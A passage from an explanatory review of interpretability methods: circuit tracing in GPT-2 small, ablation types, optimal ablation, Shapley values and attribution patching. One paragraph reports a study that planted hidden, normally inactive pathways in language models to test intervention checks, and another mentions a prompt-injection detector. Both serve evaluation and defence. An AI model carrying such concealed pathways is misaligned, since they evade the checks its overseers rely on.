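should be large. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is not a demanding standard. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9, for example, lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the team had removed many other heads. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, removing the third name mover, 9.6, *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

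The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. It did worse on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but under the hardest search the two circuits did about equally badly. The case for including the other 13 heads therefore rests largely on completeness, a standard neither circuit meets.

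### Do the name movers pass the matched experiments?

Wang and colleagues were not trying to apply the criterion of matched interlevel experiments, but their results bear on all four conditions.

The name movers meet the activation condition. When the model reads the Mary sentence and favours "Mary", these heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score. The more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score, with a correlation above 0.81.

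Whether the name mover heads meet the inhibition condition depends on whether the other heads can respond to the change. Swapping out one name mover while holding the other heads fixed lowers the logit difference a lot. Removing all three while the other heads can respond lowers it by only 5%, because those heads compensate for the loss, much as one kidney does when the other is removed.

Wang and colleagues never ran a direct stimulation test. That would have meant running the model on a three-name sentence, giving the name movers their outputs from the Mary sentence, and checking whether the model answered "Mary". The copying test shows what a head would write, but not how the model would use it. In their closest experiment, they patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which Mary and John had traded roles. The name movers then attended to "John", and the model preferred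 "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is good evidence that the name movers pass information on, although other heads may also have used the altered signal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) later compared the effect of corrupting a single head with the effect of restoring it. The two effects differ for head 9.9, so a removal experiment can't replace a stimulation experiment.

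The matching condition holds for the removals, because the replacement values come from ordinary sentences with the same grammar. It fails for the copying test, because that test assumes an attention weight of 1 when the average is 0.59. The test also uses vectors from the start of the network, although the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. The condition remains untested for direct stimulation of all three heads.

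### Relevance and role

Even an attention head that passed every test might perform any of several operations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether a behaviour depends on it) from its causal role (which operation it performs). Removing a component can show the first without showing the second.

One of their examples is birdsong. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, which suggests that the region is needed for song. But if a surgeon permanently destroys the region, the bird soon recovers. This is because sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so the effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. *The Song Must Go On* describes a similar recovery in five finches after researchers cut through HVC, a song area, on both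 sides of the brain. The birds' song was slower and distorted at first, but the distortion disappeared within days.

Stimulation results can also be ambiguous. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such experiments, stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus in a primate's brain makes its eyes move. Permanently destroying one of these regions causes only temporary problems, but destroying both causes lasting ones. Stimulation alone would not show how the two regions normally share control of eye movements.

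Ablating an attention head is more like silencing the finch's brain region than destroying it, because the model isn't retrained afterwards. Later layers can't adapt to the unusual input, so the measured effect may overstate the head's contribution. It may also understate the contribution, because other heads can compensate within the same run.

To establish a role, Hu and colleagues would have researchers state the operation and work out which later quantities it should change and which it should leave alone. Wang and colleagues' study of the S-inhibition heads is a good example. Removing these heads would hurt performance whether they passed on the name "John" or its position in the sentence. The team therefore patched in outputs from sentences that changed one and not the other. The results roughly fit

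logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is original, random or reversed. Position mattered more than twice as much as the name.

This led to a prediction about the duplicate token and induction heads. If they supply the position, patching in their activations from a prompt with different names in the same positions should have little effect. Doing this caused less than 8% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while using a prompt with different positions caused at least 88%. Induction heads were already known for a different role, predicting B after A if "A B" has appeared before. Here their output points to the first "John", so a head's role, like its status as a component, depends on the behaviour being studied.

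The account also implies a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model wrongly preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding an extra mention of "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4%.

The evidence for other roles is weaker. The team skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and speculated that the negative name movers may hedge against confident mistakes. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) links the negative heads to *copy suppression*, a behaviour that appears in many circuits.

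### Circuits in newer models

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Much of the later work automates the search and drops most of the emphasis on roles. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A program scores every connection on each prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top-scoring connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. This works on models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it only identifies which connections are important and does not determine what they do.

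*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also automates part of the search for roles. Its method finds the earlier units that caused a head to attend to a token, then uses a language model to describe the signals those units sent. For example, Gemma-2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, an MLP block writes a signal that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also stops tracing at MLP blocks, so it can't identify what caused a block to send its signal.

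### Do the prompts decide which components turn up?

Researchers pick the behaviour and the prompts, so they may also be picking the components. Rai and colleagues show how serious this can be. They ran an automated search on Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of prompts: arithmetic problems, questions about which object is in which box, and an even mixture of the two. On their scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything.

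| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, and nothing in its scores reveals that it combines two mechanisms.

Nobody would mix these tasks by accident, but the same problem can go unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as two-person and three-person versions of the Mary sentence. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. Franco and colleagues found that even the two name orders lead to different circuits in GPT-2 small. In BABA sentences, head 9.9 relies on a signal marking "Mary" as the second item in a pair. In ABBA sentences "Mary" comes first, so the head relies on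 more general cues. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between them, although its learned features otherwise agreed closely with the original head groups.

One reply to the complaint about choosing a behaviour, in line with Craver and colleagues, is that components are relative to a behaviour anyway. This is fair, but it doesn't justify any particular set of prompts. A researcher who averages over ABBA and BABA sentences may believe she has found one mechanism when there are two.

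A more practical response is to sort the prompts by the model's activity. Rai and colleagues group prompts with similar connection scores before searching for circuits, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test. Franco and colleagues trace each prompt separately and need no comparison prompts. Both methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. The connection scores still depend on a choice of comparison, and Franco and colleagues have to choose a target answer and a threshold for attention. They also traced only sentences that the model got right.

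A circuit can reproduce nearly all of a model's correct answers but few of its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that under mean ablation the 26-head circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. They then restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence, making 63 additions in all. On new sentences, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Many errors have such narrow margins that a small disturbance could flip the answer, and in newer models several of the gaps shrank when the team compared only answers with equally narrow margins. The gap for the Mary sentences persisted.

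Whether the restored heads are components depends on how researchers define the behaviour. If the behaviour is preferring the name that appears only once, an error is a failure of the behaviour, and its cause may lie outside the circuit. If it is the model's choice between the two names, right or wrong, then whatever produces the errors belongs in the circuit. Rai and colleagues study only tasks that a model performs reasonably well, because they consider a circuit meaningful only for reliable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues think an explanation should cover mistakes too. Their view seems right if the aim is to predict what the model will do, because a circuit that answers correctly where the model doesn't can't explain the model's error.

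## What does removing a unit measure?

Most of the evidence so far comes from removing something and watching the output. The *ablation effect* of a unit u is the output before the removal minus the output after it:

e(u) = F(M) − F(M∖u)

Here M is the full model, M∖u is the model without the unit, and F is the chosen measure, such as the average logit difference over a set of prompts. A positive effect means the model does worse without the unit. Some units, such as the negative name mover heads, have negative effects.

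Defining how a transformer behaves without a particular head is hard, because the later layers still compute with whatever numbers they receive in its place. Researchers have to replace the head's output with some value, and no value is equivalent to the head's absence.

### What goes in the unit's place

The simplest choice is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments but concedes that it is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a unit to be neutral at zero. To see what zero removes, it helps to split a head's output on an input x into two parts, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, do:

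a(x) = μ + δ(x)

μ is the head's average output over some reference inputs, and δ(x) is whatever is particular to x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used on the Mary sentences, leaves μ in place and removes only δ(x).

The difference matters when μ is large. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. The later layers have learned to depend on the 100, so zeroing the head could wreck the model even though the head carries no information. The first-layer heads in the paper's small transformer seem to be a mild case of this. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

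Nanda's head is a standing condition, like the bottom bracket of a bicycle. Such a head looks important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. A researcher who picks one of these methods is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether standing conditions count as components.

The other common methods replace the activation with one from a different input or with a constant that someone has searched for:

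| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What the effect measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loss of the unit's whole output, including any constant part | The unit may never be near zero |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | Loss of whatever varies across those inputs | The average may not resemble any real activation |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, drawn at random | Loss of the same information, plus the harm done by false information | Harm from false information can be most of the effect |
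| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input that differs in a few words | Loss of what differs between the two inputs | Needs matched pairs, which many behaviours don't allow |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | The loss that no constant can avoid | Needs a separate search for each unit and set of prompts |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation to zero ablation because they keep the model's activations closer to their usual values.

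### States the network never enters

A head's output may never be exactly zero on real text. Setting it to zero can therefore give the later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from how those layers process it.

Using real activations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two neurons' activations, plotted as points, always fall within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. If we combine the first neuron's value from (r, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, r), we get (r, r). Each value is normal for its neuron, but the pair never occurs because it is r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

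Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it sets off a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The two are hard to tell apart. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could fire when an experimenter altered an activation. On a task about "he" and "she", they used greater distance from the nearest normal activation to pick out the interventions that had worked through a planted pathway. This did worse than guessing in all four models.

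In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the check can miss a pathway in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is unusual, as at the point (r, r).

### How much the choice matters

Researchers often report that they repeated an experiment with another kind of ablation and got similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, replacing the outputs of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered the score on a set of school maths problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block in GPT-2 small ranked highest for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation, and replacement with activations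 from other prompts.

Zero and mean ablation can agree simply because a model's average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical performance from the two methods in seven models. In five of them the correlation was at least 0.988, but those models' average activations are almost exactly zero, so the two methods made nearly the same change. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. GPT-2 small is also the model researchers have used for much of the work on circuits.

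The choice can also matter little for one test and a great deal for another. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, picked out the units that contributed most to each prediction of a model built like GPT-2 small, then either removed them or removed everything else:

| Replacement | Predictions that changed when these units were removed | Predictions that survived when only these units were kept |
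|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

Zero's far better result in the last column has little to do with the chosen units. Most of what this model writes at a given position lowers the score of the word it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything except the chosen units removes that effect, so the word's score can be higher than in the intact model. A circuit's faithfulness score can be inflated in the same way, because it is also a keep-only test.

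### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to settle the choice by asking what an ablation is for, which they take to be measuring how well the model could have done at the task without the unit. On their account, an ablation can do harm in two ways, and only the first reflects what the unit contributed. *Deletion* removes information that the unit carried about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state they have never been in.

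Their example is a classifier that has only two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies on a single unit to tell them apart. It gives x the first label with probability 1 and x′ the second label with probability 1. If the unit's information were removed and the model's output adjusted sensibly, each label would get a probability of 0.5 on x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output would be log 2, about 0.69. But if we run the model on x with the unit set to its value from x′, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. Both cases remove the unit's information about x, so the divergence beyond log 2 is due to spoofing.

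*Optimal ablation* replaces the activation with the constant a* that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals on average:

a* = argminₐ E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))]

Mₐ(X) is the model's output on a random prompt X with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the distance between two outputs. Li and Janson start with a at the unit's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation replaces a unit's output with the constant that minimizes expected loss, and no ablation that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can at best match it. Resample ablation draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. All these methods remove all the information the unit carried about the input. So if zero ablation raises the loss more than optimal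 ablation does, the excess must come from spoofing, meaning that the inserted value misleads later parts of the network.

Li and Janson measured the effects of ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the Mary task. For the median unit, the effect of optimal ablation was 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 11.1% of that of zero ablation. By this reckoning, almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect for that unit came from the inserted zero itself.

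The ranking of units also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation is the best of the earlier methods where good matched prompts exist. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Li and Janson also searched, under each kind of ablation, for circuits of 1,000 connections that would keep the model's outputs on the Mary task as close as possible to the originals. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a 32% smaller loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, and a 62% smaller loss than the best under mean ablation. They then compared the best circuits from an automated search with the one Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. Under optimal ablation, a circuit of the same size improved on the hand-traced one by 29%, while under the other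 methods even smaller circuits improved on it by 84–85%. Li and Janson count the smaller gap in favour of their method because the hand-traced circuit came from a thorough study of the model. This is weak support, since that circuit failed Wang and colleagues' own completeness test.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that the optimal constant does the least damage. Whether that is the right thing to measure depends on the question. Nanda's head would get an effect of zero, because the constant 100 replaces it perfectly. If every prompt had the answer "Mary", a constant that wrote "Mary" would also replace a name mover perfectly. Well-chosen constants may also perform some of the circuit's computation. Li and Janson limit this risk by training one constant per unit. They say that training one per connection might add to the model's computing power.

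### When two units can do the same job

A better replacement value doesn't help if another unit can fill in. Take a network with three units whose output is

max(A, B) + C

with A = 1, B = 0.9 and C = 0.3, and let removal mean setting a unit to zero. The full output is 1.3.

| Removed | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Removing units one at a time ranks C first and B last, even though A and B together account for 1.0 of the 1.3, ten times the sum of their separate effects. Removing B has no effect while A is present, but it has an effect of 0.9 once A is gone. The name mover heads and their backups are a real example. C's rank also depends on how it is removed. If C is 0.3 on every input, mean ablation will put its effect at zero, because it replaces C with the same value.

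One way to deal with this is to average over many states of the network. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out the winnings of a team, is a unit's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding units. We start with every unit removed, restore them one at a time, and note how much the output rises at each step. For n units,

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

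where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units restored before i, and v(S) is the output with only S in place. Three units have six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.45** | **0.3** |

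C now ranks last. The three values add up to 1.3, the full output. Shapley values always add up to the full output when the output is zero with all units removed. Units that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and a unit that never adds anything gets zero. If two measures are added together, each unit's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two measures. No other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

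These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to share credit, but they don't show that it identifies components. B gets 0.45 although it contributes nothing on this input. The maximum comes from A, and a small change to B would make no difference. By comparison, each of a person's two kidneys would get half the credit for regulating the blood, and each does some of the regulating. The Shapley value thus gives an idle spare like B almost the same share as a working kidney. If a component must lie causally between input and output, B is not a component on this input, though it would become one if A failed.

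Li and Janson point out that computing Shapley values still requires choosing a kind of ablation, so the averaging doesn't fix spoofing. Averaging may make spoofing worse, because on average half of the other units are missing when a unit's effect is measured, and the network is then much further from its normal state than after a single removal.

### Shapley values in a large model

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to several networks under the name *multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis*. The smallest networks classified handwritten digits, and they removed neurons from these by setting them to zero. Some of these networks were trained with *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. In a regularised network with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing,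 while removing the other 160 did not lower accuracy. Without regularisation, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed, so the work was spread across more neurons.

The largest network in the study was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative processing blocks, called *experts*, and uses two of them for each token. The 256 experts can be ordered in 256! ways, so the team sampled 1,000 orders. This took just under nine days on one high-end processor.

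Removing one expert in the first layer reduced accuracy by about 16%, averaged over tests of arithmetic, language identification and capital cities, whereas removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. The team then ranked the experts by their values for arithmetic and tested the ranking on school maths problems. The full model solved about 65% of these. Accuracy fell by 14% without the 70 lowest-ranked experts and to zero without the top 40. Removing only the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy.

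The ranking carried over to a related task, which is some evidence that it reflects more than noise. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking doesn't show how the experts contribute. The expert that mattered for everything might, like GPT-2 small's MLP blocks, only be needed for the later layers to work normally.

### An audit of one ablation experiment

All this assumes that the experimenter removed the intended unit. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked a piece of existing code for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did something else.

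Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, which are then multiplied by a matrix that mixes the heads' results. Removing head 3, for example, requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The code zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each one already combined results from all 12 heads. This mistake is easy to make because programmers usually intervene through a *hook*, a function attached to a point in the network, and the output of the whole attention block is the natural place to attach one.

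Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a copying task in which the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common, though nothing about the faulty ranking would have looked wrong on its own.

Huang next had to choose how to measure the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. For comparison, Huang also gave the model simple additions, and it got none of them right, so its accuracy there could not fall any further. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, which can change in both cases.

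Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the right word's probability by about 0.66. To judge whether this was a lot, Huang used *matched controls*, sets of other heads that resemble the chosen set in some respect:

| Heads | Average effect on new examples | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
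|---|---|---|
| The chosen five | 0.412 | – |
| Five heads at random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 1,000 draws of either kind equalled the chosen five, giving p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow. This rules out little beyond a lucky selection. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the top five were almost certain to beat random heads on the second half.

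Huang also ran a harder test, which checked whether the five heads matter for copying in particular, by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The chosen heads kept their advantage over the controls in that run, but the evidence that they were specific to copying did not hold up. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the top five heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001). Addition is an awkward comparison, though, because neither model can do it.

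Which heads these are is another reason for caution. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to everything that follows. None is among the four induction heads in the Mary circuit, although induction heads are known for copying repeated sequences. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads perform the copying, and notes that zeroing them puts the model in an unfamiliar state. Huang did not repeat the experiment by replacing the heads' outputs with their means, which would have been worth doing because the two methods can disagree so much in this model.

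Controls can change how we interpret a result, even without statistics. Park and colleagues studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Removing heads that had become active during that training lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6, but removing heads they had traced on trivia questions lowered it to zero. This comparison weakens the case that the first group specifically supports reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing any of the three groups of heads they tried raised the score from 40.0 to at least 50.0.

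### Removal and retraining

Engineers often use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which they train a new network without the part and compare it with the original. Tian (2026) found in *Beyond receptive fields* that the two experiments can give very different results.

Tian's networks label every position in a long sequence, for example with the ancestry of each stretch of a genome. They contain blocks that let each position use information from further away. On simulated genomes, removing these blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while training a network without them from the start lowered it by only 4.2 points. On real genetic data, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points.

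The cause was a second function of the blocks. Each contained a *normalisation* layer, which rescales activations using their average and spread. These layers computed the average and spread over the whole sequence, which gave every position a rough summary of all the others. Removing the blocks removed part of this information. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers.

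To confirm this, Tian changed only the normalisation. Removing a unit hurt performance 9.1 to 9.8 times as much as retraining without it when the normalisation pooled information along the sequence, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much when it didn't. Standard transformers normalise each token separately, so they don't have this pathway, but a head or MLP block may also have a second function that removal disrupts.

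Retraining is no substitute for removal if we want to know how an existing network works, because the retrained network may use a different mechanism. Tian's trained networks did depend on their long-range blocks, but this doesn't show that the task requires the long reach those blocks provide.

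## What does an attribution score measure, and does it agree with ablation?

Measuring units one at a time is slow, because each removal or replacement needs its own run of the model on every prompt. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often use an *attribution score*, which estimates a unit's effect without intervening on that unit separately.

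### A straight-line estimate

The most common score comes from *attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed as a cheap substitute for activation patching. Suppose that a unit has activation a on the Mary sentence and a + δ on a matched sentence, and that F is the logit difference. Activation patching measures the exact change:

Δ = F(a + δ) − F(a)

Attribution patching uses the gradient ∇F(a), which is the rate at which F changes as the unit's activation moves away from a. It multiplies this rate by the size of the move:

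Δ̂ = δ · ∇F(a)

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. It extends the slope at a in a straight line to a + δ. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the gradients for every unit in one backward pass, so scoring the whole model takes only two forward passes (one per sentence) and one backward pass.

For zero ablation, δ is −a, so the estimated drop in the output is a · ∇F(a), or *gradient times activation*. Take the small network from the last section, whose output is max(A, B) + C with A = 1, B = 0.9 and C = 0.3. The gradients are 1, 0 and 1, because a slight change to B doesn't change the output while A is larger. The scores are 1, 0 and 0.3, which ranks the units A, C, B. Removing them one at a time ranked them C, A, B, and Shapley values ranked them A, B, C.

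The scores for B and C exactly match the effects of removing them. The score for A is ten times too high because the slope is 1 only until A falls to 0.9, where B takes over.

### Flat points and cancelling effects

Overestimates like this one are fairly easy to catch. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a first pass, then running exact patching on the units with the highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous, because the second pass skips units that score near zero.

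One cause of disagreement is saturation. As a single key changes, a head's attention to that token follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x measures how well the key matches the query relative to the other keys. At x = 6 the attention weight is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat (slope about 0.0025). If patching the key lowers x to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The straight-line estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is 44 times too small. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the computation after them. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

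Another cause is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01. Kramár and colleagues look for such units by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores. They also patch random groups of the low-scoring units to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

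The choice of measure can also make the gradient zero. Some researchers prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the logit difference because it works for any task. But the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. Hanna and colleagues point out that plain attribution patching would then give every unit a score of zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the main source of error by writing out the next term of the expansion:

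Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how F curves. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the neuron, rather than from the neuron's own nonlinear function. The two kinds of curvature were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and using the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimate made it far worse.

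Calculating the whole term takes one more backward pass and usually helps. For example, head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in the Mary circuit, ranked 7th under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th. But the correction can fail when the patch is large. In Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the Mary task from 22% to 47%, and Zhang and Wang had to split the patch into several small steps to bring the error below its original level.

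### Averaging along a path, and relevance patching

Hanna and colleagues deal with flat points by measuring the gradient in several places. Their method, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), scores the connections, or edges, between units. It blends the token vectors of the two sentences in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

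score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(blend k), for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ are the sending unit's outputs on the two sentences, L is the measure with its sign reversed, and the gradient is with respect to the receiving unit's input. If a change affects the measure, the gradient must be non-zero somewhere along the path between the two sentences, even if it is zero at the start. Five blends are usually enough.

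This average does not necessarily converge on the effect of changing one unit alone. In the small network, suppose we increase A from 0 to 1 while holding B at 0.9. The gradient is 0 for nine tenths of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.1, which is exactly the effect of removing A. But EAP-IG blends the inputs, so all the activations move together. If A, B and C grow from zero in proportion, A is always larger than B, and the scores are still 1, 0 and 0.3. Moving each unit separately would fix this, but it would lose most of the saving in computation. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days of processor time per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

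*Relevance patching* (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still uses a single backward pass, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a network's output among the units below, one layer at a time. In practice, RelP treats some of the nonlinear parts of the model as constants. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient includes the rate at which Φ changes with x, whereas RelP holds Φ fixed and uses the ratio of output to input. It also fixes the factor by which each normalisation layer rescales the residual stream.

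These rules aim to keep total relevance constant from layer to layer. That doesn't guarantee a closer approximation to patching, so the only way to know whether the rules work is to compare their scores with the results of exact patching.

### Two scores that don't use gradients

*Direct logit attribution* works because the residual stream is a sum. The final multiplication uses a weight vector for each token, and subtracting the vector for "John" from the vector for "Mary" gives a direction w. A head's score is the dot product w · h, where h is the head's output. This is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference, apart from the rescaling by the last normalisation layer. The score leaves out the head's effects through later layers, so the S-inhibition heads, which work by influencing the name movers, could score close to zero.

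Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) used this projection on a classifier that detects prompt injection, the practice of hiding malicious instructions in text that a model will read. When they removed the six heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks, the classifier missed 161 more attacks out of roughly 10,000. They attribute the small size of this loss to compensation by other heads. They also warn that vectors from earlier layers don't align well with the final direction.

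Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use a more compute-intensive method called COAR. They remove a random 5% or 10% of an image classifier's units, record the output, and repeat this tens of thousands of times. They then fit a linear model that predicts the output by adding up a score for each remaining unit. On removals not used to fit it, the linear model predicted the output better than scores from gradients or from removing one unit at a time.

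COAR scores depend on how many units one removes at a time. If each unit in the small network has a 50% chance of being removed, the fitted scores are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.3, the same as the Shapley values. If each has a 10% chance, the scores are 0.19, 0.09 and 0.3, and C goes from the lowest score to the highest.

### How closely do the estimates match exact patching?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both gradient-style methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of Mary sentences in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of them, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

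| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
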